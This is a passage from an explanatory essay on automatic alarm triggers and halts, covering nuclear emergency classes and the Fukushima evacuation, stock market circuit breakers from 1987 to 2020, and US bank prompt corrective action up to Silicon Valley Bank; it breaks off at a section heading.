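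A real accident can skip rungs. If the pipe broke suddenly, the first declaration might be an alert or a site area emergency. There are also fewer steps down than up. After an alert, the plant can return to a lower class or end the emergency, but after a general emergency it goes directly into a recovery phase, because a damaged core needs care for years.

Under these triggers, the operators at Three Mile Island could have declared an alert within about 20 minutes, because the emergency pumps started about two minutes after the first fault. This assumes they would have realised that the reactor was losing water. The 15-minute limit starts when the information is available to the operators, whether or not they understand it, but a confused crew could still misread its instruments and miss the deadline.

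No American plant has declared a general emergency since the four classes were introduced, so the top rung is untested in a real accident. Site area emergencies are also very rare. In March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia hit a support for a power line while one of the backup generators was out for maintenance. The other generator started and then stopped, and staff declared a site area emergency. They restored power to the safety equipment after 36 minutes, before the core was in danger.

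### Scrams and severity ratings

Declaring an emergency determines what people must do but has no direct effect on the reactor. A separate system shuts the reactor down automatically, without human approval, in what is called a scram. When readings such as pressure or power go outside their limits, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Designers usually require at least two of three or four independent sensor channels to agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither shut the reactor down nor prevent a shutdown.

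An automatic halt suits reactors well because the main loss from a false alarm is electricity output. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a day's output from a 1,000-megawatt reactor is worth about $1 million, far less than the cost of a damaged core.

A reactor is also still dangerous after a scram, because the fuel goes on producing heat from radioactive decay. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and under 1% after a day, which is enough to melt the core without cooling. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima scrammed as designed, and the accidents happened afterwards.

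The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 0, for no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The scale measures severity and does not prescribe any action. The country where the event happened can revise the rating as it learns more.

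### Chernobyl and the duty to tell other countries

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, the nearest town, about 36 hours later, but said nothing to other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

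Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it came into force in October 1986. It applies when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government concerned must then "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with details such as the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather.

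The convention is much looser than the American rules. It sets no radiation level at which notice becomes compulsory and no deadline in minutes, and the country where the accident happened decides whether another country could be at risk. A government that wants to delay can argue that it doesn't yet know whether there is such a risk. But Chernobyl showed that a large release is hard to hide for more than a couple of days, which gives governments a practical reason to comply.

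### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and its three operating reactors shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and over the next four days all three cores melted. At 4:45 p.m. that first afternoon, the plant's owner reported that it might have lost emergency cooling, but the prime minister did not declare a nuclear emergency until 7:03 p.m. The orders to the public then widened four times in four days.

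| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 8:50 p.m. | Leave within 2 km (from the prefecture) |
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | Leave within 3 km; stay indoors from 3 to 10 km |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Leave within 10 km |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Leave within 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
| 22 April | Leave certain contaminated areas beyond 20 km within about a month |

Because the zones grew in stages, many people moved several times. A parliamentary inquiry found that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the 3 km order went out. Some people from the town of Namie fled north-west, the direction of the worst fallout. The government had a computer system to forecast where a plume would go but did not share the forecasts with them.

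Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident 4 on the INES scale on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7, the highest level, on 12 April. The rating took a month to reach 7 because it depended on estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. This did not delay the 20 km evacuation, which the government ordered on 12 March. But the slow rating probably damaged trust in official statements, especially because France's nuclear regulator had already suggested a 6 in the first week.

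American officials went much further than Japanese ones. On 16 March they advised US citizns within 50 miles (80 km) to leave, partly because they wrongly believed that a pool of used fuel at the plant had lost its water. As in 1979, the NRC recommended an evacuation based on a mistake about the plant's condition.

### The harm from leaving

The first evacuation was deadly for the sick. About 850 patients were in hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km, and at least 60 of them had died by the end of March. Some spent hours on buses without medical staff, including a group from Futaba Hospital who travelled more than 200 km, over three times the distance to their shelter. Researchers led by Shuhei Nomura followed residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma and found that their death rate over the following year was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rate varied a lot between homes, which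 suggests that how staff organised the move mattered.

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that evacuation spared adults in the 20 km zone a dose of up to about 50 millisieverts (5 rem). On the usual assumptions, that dose raises a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer by about a quarter of a percentage point, with death generally coming decades later. By comparison, about 7% of the patients died within three weeks. The evacuation did not cause all of those deaths, since the hospitals had lost power, supplies and staff, and some patients were already close to death. Even so, many of the patients would almost certainly have been safer waiting indoors for an ambulance and a bed elsewhere.

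A separate dispute concerns the years healthy people spent away from home. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues examined long-term and permanent moves after Chernobyl and Fukushima. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the life expectancy it adds. A J-value above 1 means the money would be better spent elsewhere. They concluded that relocation was unjustified for 75% of the 335,000 people who moved after Chernobyl and for all 160,000 who moved after Fukushima. Tunnicliffe, in *People should stay in their homes after a nuclear accident*, writes that the Japanese authorities relocated 111,000 people, so the 160,000 probably includes people who left by choice.

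A J-value above 1 means that a measure extended life too little to justify its cost. A measure can fail that test and still save lives, so this result does not prove that relocation took more life than it saved, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The deaths in the Fukushima evacuation are separate evidence. Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. That count includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so nobody knows exactly how many of the deaths resulted from evacuating because of radiation.

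The J-value is contested because it puts a price on life expectancy and leaves open how to value a lost home or community. Three scholars criticised the paper, and *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson on J-value assessment of relocation measures* (2018) answers them.

Defenders of the evacuation reply that officials couldn't know how much radiation would escape. The disaster had knocked out 23 of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors, and much of the plant's instrumentation had no power. By luck, most of the material blew out to sea. In late March, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave areas as far as 170 km away. Given what people knew at the time, moving healthy residents out of the first few kilometres was sensible, because they could come back if the danger passed.

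That defence works well for the first days and weakens with time. By the summer, officials had fallout measurements and could compare the dose in each town with the effects of staying away, yet many areas stayed closed for years. The defence is weak for hospital patients even on the first night, because evacuation can't be reversed for a frail person who dies on the bus. The cost C in the cost-loss rule is much higher for them than for a healthy family with a car, so they need a higher threshold for leaving, or a sheltered building where they can stay.

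Since 2012, Japan's guidelines have used conditions at the plant, instead of computer forecasts of the dose, to trigger the first protective measures. People within about 5 km leave early. Those farther out, up to about 30 km, shelter first and leave if measurements show that they should. Some hospitals near reactors have added filtered ventilation so that patients can stay inside.

### American rules in 2025 and 2026

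The United States is now reconsidering how far from a reactor this kind of planning should extend. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations by 23 November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC (2026) announced the main proposal for reactors on 1 July.

The emergency planning zone would generally have a radius of 2 to 10 miles instead of about 10, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. For reactors with less than 300 megawatts of thermal power, it could end at the site boundary. The 50-mile zone for food and water would disappear, although plants would still need plans to protect both. An existing plant could apply to shrink its zone only after state, local and tribal authorities had agreed.

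A second change affects the ladder more directly. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) let small and novel reactors follow performance-based standards instead of Appendix E, which contains the four classes and the 15-minute limits. The new proposal would give every reactor that choice. A plant that took it would no longer have to meet Appendix E's deadlines, though the NRC would still treat classifying an emergency and notifying the authorities as essential functions. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the separate rules for advanced reactors that the NRC approved in March 2026 make risk assessment central to emergency planning. Those rules keep emergency classes and the one-hour limit for telling the NRC.

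None of the July proposal was in force by early October 2026. The NRC's chairman hoped for a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The first major reactor rule the agency completed under the president's order concerns test data from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

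The NRC makes two arguments for smaller zones. The first is that studies since 1978 indicate that severe accidents would usually release less material, and more slowly, than planners assumed when they chose 10 miles. The second is that prompt evacuation can do more harm than good, which the evacuation deaths at Fukushima support. The agency would therefore reserve prompt evacuation for the most severe accidents and otherwise let officials decide from conditions at the time.

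The NRC's claim that the new zones are consistent with international standards is a weaker part of the case for the proposal. The NRC cites the IAEA's recommendation of a 3 to 5 km zone for immediate action around large reactors, but leaves out the second zone the IAEA recommends, of 15 to 30 km, where authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people quickly. The NRC says that emergency plans could support a wider response if an accident required one. Pennsylvania's planners had to attempt this in 1979, when they had a weekend to extend their 5-mile plans to 20 miles.

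## Trading halts on stock markets since 1987

American stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988, and some proposals for AI systems borrow the name. A halt stops people from selling without removing their reasons for wanting to sell, much as an emergency shutdown stops a nuclear reactor's chain reaction but leaves the fuel hot. Traders can see when the market is nearing the trigger and sell before it gets there, so a badly chosen trigger may help cause the fall it is meant to interrupt.

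### What the Brady report expected of a halt

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, far more than on either of the two worst days of the 1929 crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by the banker Nicholas Brady, traced much of the selling to a few large institutions. Some of them used portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling more shares or share futures as prices fall. The strategy depends on others being ready to buy, and in October 1987 too many institutions tried to sell at once. The task force called their mistaken confidence that they could find buyers an "illusion of liquidity".

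The Brady report listed three expected benefits of planned trading halts. First, traders would have time to settle what they owed and check that everyone was solvent, which would keep credit flowing. Second, traders would have time to think, and exchanges could publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders to attract investors looking for bargains. Third, even before a crisis, investors who knew that the market might close would be less likely to adopt strategies that relied on selling huge amounts quickly.

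The report acknowledged that a halt can trap investors who want to get out and disrupt trades meant to reduce risk, but argued that a market under enough pressure stops anyway. In October 1987 the New York Stock Exchange's order system clogged up, phone lines jammed, and exchanges suspended trading in some shares, options and futures without coordinating. Brady's group thought it better to plan halts in advance and apply them to all these markets together. When only one market closes, traders can no longer use it to offset trades in another, so prices in the two can drift apart.

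### Triggers that went out of date

The exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988. A fall in the Dow of 250 points (about 12% at the time) from the previous day's close would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points (about 19%) would stop it for two hours.

The government group that proposed the triggers expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those percentages, but the exchanges did not change the triggers for more than eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996, 250 points was only 4.5% of the index. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which were still less than half the original percentages of the index.

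On 27 October 1997, worries about the financial crisis in Asia set off heavy selling. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points. That called for a one-hour halt, but the normal close was only half an hour away, so the market shut for the day.

The 350-point fall in the Dow was a drop of 4.54%. To match the 12% the designers had in mind, the Dow would have had to fall about 926 points. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) that the index had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that buyers were disappearing or that trading systems were about to fail.

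Most of the firms they interviewed said the first halt was harmless but not very useful. Their trading staff waited, and in New York most investors with standing orders left them alone or withdrew them, so the pause attracted few bargain hunters. The early close was worse, and one firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position. SEC staff thought the losses could have been far larger on a day when many options expired.

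This was a false alarm. Circuit breakers use a large fall in prices as a proxy for the real danger, which is that buyers vanish, firms fail to pay or exchanges stop working in a disorderly way. Gould, a Treasury official, had already warned in June 1988 that narrow limits would shut the market often and be "self-defeating" (Gould, 1988). The exchanges had adopted wide limits but then let them become narrow.

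In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, set at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. They also dropped the 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. so that a late fall of that size would not prevent a normal close.

### The flash crash and the present rules

The new triggers did not halt trading in the next breakdown, on 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The drop never reached 10%, and a 10% fall at that time of day would not have stopped trading anyway.

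Prices of some individual shares swung much more than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

The only automatic halt that day came at about 2:45, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds in its main futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, after a rapid 5% fall. The price began to recover soon after trading resumed. A single episode can't prove that the halt caused the recovery, but it does show that a halt can be useful even if it lasts much less than an hour.

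In 2012 the SEC approved new market-wide rules and a separate system for single shares. The market-wide rules use the S&P 500, which covers far more companies than the Dow, and measure the fall from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's triggers are as follows.

| Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4:00 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
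| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index fell to 5,580 at 10:00 a.m., trading would resume at 10:15. The index could then rise and fall through 5,580 again without a second halt, but a fall to 5,220 would stop trading for another 15 minutes.

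Under the stand-down rule, trading resumes after a set time, and nobody has to show that the danger has passed. This avoids an argument about when to reopen, but it also means that trading can resume while people are still panicking. Each share restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and finds a price that matches as many as possible.

A 15-minute halt takes up less than 4% of the trading day. Under the cost-loss rule, such a brief interruption justifies a fairly low trigger, provided that the halt doesn't make a crash more likely.

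### Price bands for single shares

After the flash crash, exchanges first paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved sharply within a five-minute window. From April 2013 they replaced these pauses with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades at extreme prices before halting trading altogether. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain how it works in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*.

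Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes and the permitted band is 5% either way. Nobody may trade the shares below $95 or above $105. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $95 while every buyer is offering less, the shares enter a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading carries on normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the company's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes on every exchange, then holds an auction to restart trading.

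The bands move with the five-minute average price once it has changed by at least 1%, so a share can lose a third of its value in a day without a pause if it falls gradually. The market-wide rules instead depend on how far the market has fallen.

Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, so the lower rung was usually enough. After a full pause, prices tended to return to the range allowed before it, which suggests that a temporary shortage of orders caused many pauses. But Moise and Flaherty found no fewer cancelled trades, their measure of obvious pricing errors, than under the earlier system of simple five-minute pauses. Pauses became rarer for large companies and more frequent for small ones.

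### More than 1,200 pauses in a day

On 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy pushed down share prices around the world, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them involved 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

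The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was already down more than 5% and S&P 500 futures had reached their 5% limit. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late, because staff set opening prices by hand when orders were badly out of balance. In the first 15 minutes of the trading day, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

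An ETF's price normally stays near the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, nearly half of the shares that the funds held were not yet trading, so traders couldn't tell what many of the funds were worth. Late openings can't fully explain the swings in fund prices, because the main fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly even though all the Nasdaq's own shares had opened on time.

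Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared the ETFs that paused with those that didn't. They divided 926 ETFs into quarters by how closely each normally followed the S&P 500. Funds in the quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the quarter that followed it least closely. Investors rushing to reduce their exposure to American shares probably sold those funds first. Funds with the biggest jumps in trading and the sharpest drops in orders waiting to be filled were also more likely to pause.

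In that sample, 78% of the funds that paused had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, even though the bands were then twice their usual width. The episode exposed a weakness in using a separate alarm for each security when they all respond to the same shock. A pause in one ETF may help its buyers and sellers find each other, but hundreds of pauses at once remove the prices that traders need to value other securities. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the index fell less than 7%.

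### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% trigger stopped the whole market for the first time on 9 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread and oil prices collapsed. It did so three more times in the next seven trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
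| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

At the SEC's request, a working group of the exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges had promptly stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 securities. Every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then moved less sharply from second to second.

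The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that the halt mechanism worked. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so prices might have settled without a halt. The exchanges were also evaluating their own system, with advice from large trading and investment firms.

The halt on 16 March began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 companies had started trading on their main exchange. Futures had hit their limit overnight and the index ended the day down 12%, so the fall was real. The working group saw no need to prevent halts so early in the day. According to MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finance professor Hui Chen asked whether such frequent pauses were necessary after a major shock to the economy. A pause can't restore the old price if investors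 are selling because companies are worth less, but it can give them time to work out what the companies are now worth.

The review also found that one step in the automatic system was manual. Software checked the index every second and sent the halt message to the stock exchanges, but CME's staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts began.

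The company that publishes the S&P 500 followed the MWCB Working Group's advice and planned a second, independent calculation of the index to guard against a false reading. Reactor designers similarly use several sensors. CME had already changed its rules in October 2020 so that futures trading resumes five minutes before share trading, which gives investors an idea of where prices are heading. The SEC made the market-wide circuit breaker rules permanent in 2022.

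### The magnet effect

Everyone in the market can see how far the index is from the next trigger. If traders sell sooner because they fear a halt, their selling pushes the index towards the trigger, which economists call the magnet effect. In a 1994 theoretical model by the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, people who have to trade prefer to spread their orders over time, because a large order moves the price against them. The prospect of a halt leads them to trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

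A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to rush a sale before a possible halt. A fund has to sell two blocks of shares today. Each sale pushes down the price, costing the fund $10,000 per block if it sells them an hour apart, or $40,000 in total if it sells both at once. Waiting therefore saves $20,000 if the market stays open. But if the market shuts for the day before the second sale, the fund expects to lose $60,000 on the second block instead of $10,000. The average cost of waiting is then $20,000 plus $50,000 times the probability of a halt, so the fund should sell both blocks now if that probability is above 40%.

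If the halt instead lasts only 15 minutes and raises the loss on the second block to $15,000, waiting costs at most $25,000 and the fund has no reason to rush. A halt that ends the trading day should therefore produce a much stronger magnet effect than a short one.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, comparing a model market that had a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that didn't. Optimistic investors borrow to buy shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly if prices fall. As a halt approaches, they have to cut their borrowing, and the price moves towards what pessimists think the shares are worth. The circuit breaker generally lowered share prices in the model, as MIT Sloan reports, and made them more volatile near the trigger.

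The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the case for circuit breakers is stronger in models where some traders know more than others, including a 1991 model by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein. In these models, a pause can help by giving people time to learn what is causing a wave of selling.

China's new circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016 and was tied to the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both triggers. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

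The design resembled the American rules that had failed in October 1997.

| Rules | First halt | Next halt | Effect of the next halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988 | 12% | 19% | Two-hour stop |
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | One-hour stop, which ended the day |
| United States, from April 1998 | 10% | 20% | Stop of one or two hours, or for the day after 2 p.m. |
| United States, approved in 2012 | 7% | 13% | 15-minute stop |
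| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | End of the day's trading |

When trading resumed after the short halt at 5% in China, a further fall of only about two percentage points would close the market and trap anyone who had not yet sold. In the invented example, selling at once makes sense in that situation. The circuit breaker was not the only cause of the slide, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The CSI 300 fell about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January, when there was no circuit breaker.

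### The American evidence

In their 1998 report on the halts of 27 October 1997, SEC staff found mixed evidence of a magnet effect at the 350-point trigger. The Dow came within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and trading did not surge just before the halt. The evidence was stronger at 550 points, where the next halt would end trading for the day. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by about 0.10% a minute after trading resumed, compared with 0.03% a minute before the first halt. Nearly all the firms interviewed said that the approaching closure had drawn prices down. The staff did not conclude that the trigger was to blame, because the market was already volatile and they had only one such event to study.

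After China's experience, a committee advising the SEC recommended in 2016 raising the 7% trigger back to 10%. Under that rule, the same falls in March 2020 would have halted trading only on 16 March. The MWCB Working Group rejected the change, partly because falls of 7% during the day were rare, with only 16 since 1962. It also argued that neither the 7% nor the 13% trigger could have acted as a magnet, because the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020 and settled at levels unrelated to them.

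That argument is weak for the 7% trigger, because the magnet effect concerns what people do before a halt, and where prices go afterwards is little evidence of it. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' international industry group, has better evidence. Using detailed records of orders and trades, it found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts instead of rushing to sell, and that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy interpreted the same days differently, noting that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the trigger. Both can be true, since prices can fall quickly when buyers step back, even if sellers are no more aggressive than before.

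On two other days the index came close to the 7% trigger without reaching it. It fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March 2020, in the same week as two of the halts, and about 6% on 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. If there were a strong magnet effect, with traders rushing to sell as a halt approached, the index would probably have reached the trigger on at least one of those days.

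The evidence suggests that a 15-minute halt at 7% has little or no magnet effect in the United States. There is much less evidence about the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about that trigger because the index had never come near it under the present rules.

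## Bank supervision since 1991

A bank that regulators close almost never reopens, whereas a stock exchange can resume trading 15 minutes after a halt. Bank supervisors therefore have a strong reason to wait and see whether a weak bank recovers. In 1991 the US Congress decided that they had waited too often and passed a law requiring them to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels.

Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. Once it is gone, further losses fall on depositors or on whoever insures them. In the United States, the insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which now covers up to $250,000 per depositor from a fund that banks pay into.

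### Why Congress limited discretion

Savings-and-loan associations took in savings and lent the money for houses. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Hundreds became insolvent, but regulators let them stay open, hoping they would recover. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

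An insolvent bank that stays open has a reason to gamble, because its owners have nothing left to lose. Its insured depositors have no reason to withdraw their money. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $98 million. Closing it today costs the deposit insurer $2 million. If it stays open and makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million, half the time the owners end up with $8 million, and the other half the insurer pays $12 million. The bet breaks even on average, but it triples the insurer's expected loss to $6 million.

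Supervisors of ordinary banks had also been slow to act. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half the cases, neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. GAO judged that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, though regulators may have chosen to use those powers on banks they thought they could save. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

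### Five categories of capital

Congress adopted tripwires in 1991 but tied them mainly to capital. Under this system, called prompt corrective action, a regulator must put each bank in one of five categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, while total capital also includes items such as some long-term debt. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with safer ones counted at less than full value.

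| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / all assets | What becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth; the regulator monitors it closely |
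| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator imposes at least one stronger measure, such as a sale of new shares, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less | | | The regulator generally closes the bank within 90 days |

A bank must pass every test to be in one of the top two categories. For example, a fast-growing bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised because the last is too low. For a bank in the bottom category, the regulator can choose an alternative to closure if the FDIC agrees, but it must reconsider every 90 days. Regulators have since raised the thresholds for Tier 1 capital against risk-weighted assets and added a ratio for common equity.

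They could do so because Congress set few of the numbers itself. The U.S. Code defines a significantly undercapitalised bank only as one "significantly below the required minimum level" on any measure. The 1991 law also lets regulators treat a bank as if it were in a lower category because of unsafe practices, or demand a plan if it breaches standards for matters such as management. GAO found that regulators had made little use of these standards.

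### The late signal in 2008

Prompt corrective action had its first real test in the financial crisis. From 2006 through September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories, with similar losses as a share of assets. GAO concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses, which was one of its main goals.

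The trigger was late because of how banks record losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, $88 million in deposits and $12 million in capital. Housebuilders stop paying on $16 million of the loans. The bank expects to get most of the money back, so it records a loss of only $2 million, and its capital, now about 10%, keeps it in the top category. A year later it sells the unfinished houses for $4 million. The total loss is now $12 million, and the capital is gone. Anyone counting missed payments would have seen the trouble a year earlier.

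Losses were far greater than the capital ratios implied. The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion and cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $24 billion, or 26% of those assets. If a bank's accounts are accurate, closing it when its capital falls to 2% of its assets should cost the fund almost nothing. Selling failed banks' loans in a hurry explains some of the gap, but much of it probably came from losses the banks had not yet recorded.

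There were also few false alarms, as one would expect with a threshold set so close to failure. By September 2010 only 30 of the 569 banks were open and out of trouble, and some of those may have recovered because regulators stepped in.

GAO tested earlier signals and found that bad loans and shortages of ready cash helped predict failure. They were also better than capital at identifying the banks that failed without entering the lower capital categories. Supervisors had often noticed such problems. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, but supervisors often took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days before failure.

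Regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the system for such a steep decline, but that it had still helped them close banks in an orderly way and pushed banks to raise capital. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), an internal watchdog, also found that regulators had applied the rules properly but that a system based on capital had inherent limits. GAO's figures can't measure the whole benefit, because the 569 exclude any bank that raised capital in time to avoid the lower categories. But they show that forcing supervisors to act achieves little if the trigger comes after most of the damage is done.

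GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and the regulators generally agreed. Twelve years later, they had considered triggers other than capital but had not adopted any.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in the top capital category until it failed in March 2023. It served technology companies backed by venture capital, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank keep bonds on its books at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of these losses did not reduce SVB's official capital.

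The Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its oversight of the bank within seven weeks of the failure. Its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", but also found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems to fix) when it failed, compared with about 10 at other banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

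The dates of the June downgrade and the enforcement action below come from the auditors' account in Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) dates the first concerns to 2018.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| From 2018 | Identified numerous concerns |
| June 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating |
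| August 2022 | Began work on an enforcement action |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest rate risk and planned another downgrade |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closed before they had finished the enforcement action or made the second downgrade |

In a finding, supervisors tell a bank to fix something, while a formal enforcement action is public and carries penalties. Federal Reserve staff argued that their pressure had already led SVB to replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer. American Banker reported that GAO replied that the response was inadequate and "lacked urgency". New managers could have helped over several years, but SVB still had the same bonds and depositors.

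### Two explanations for the delay
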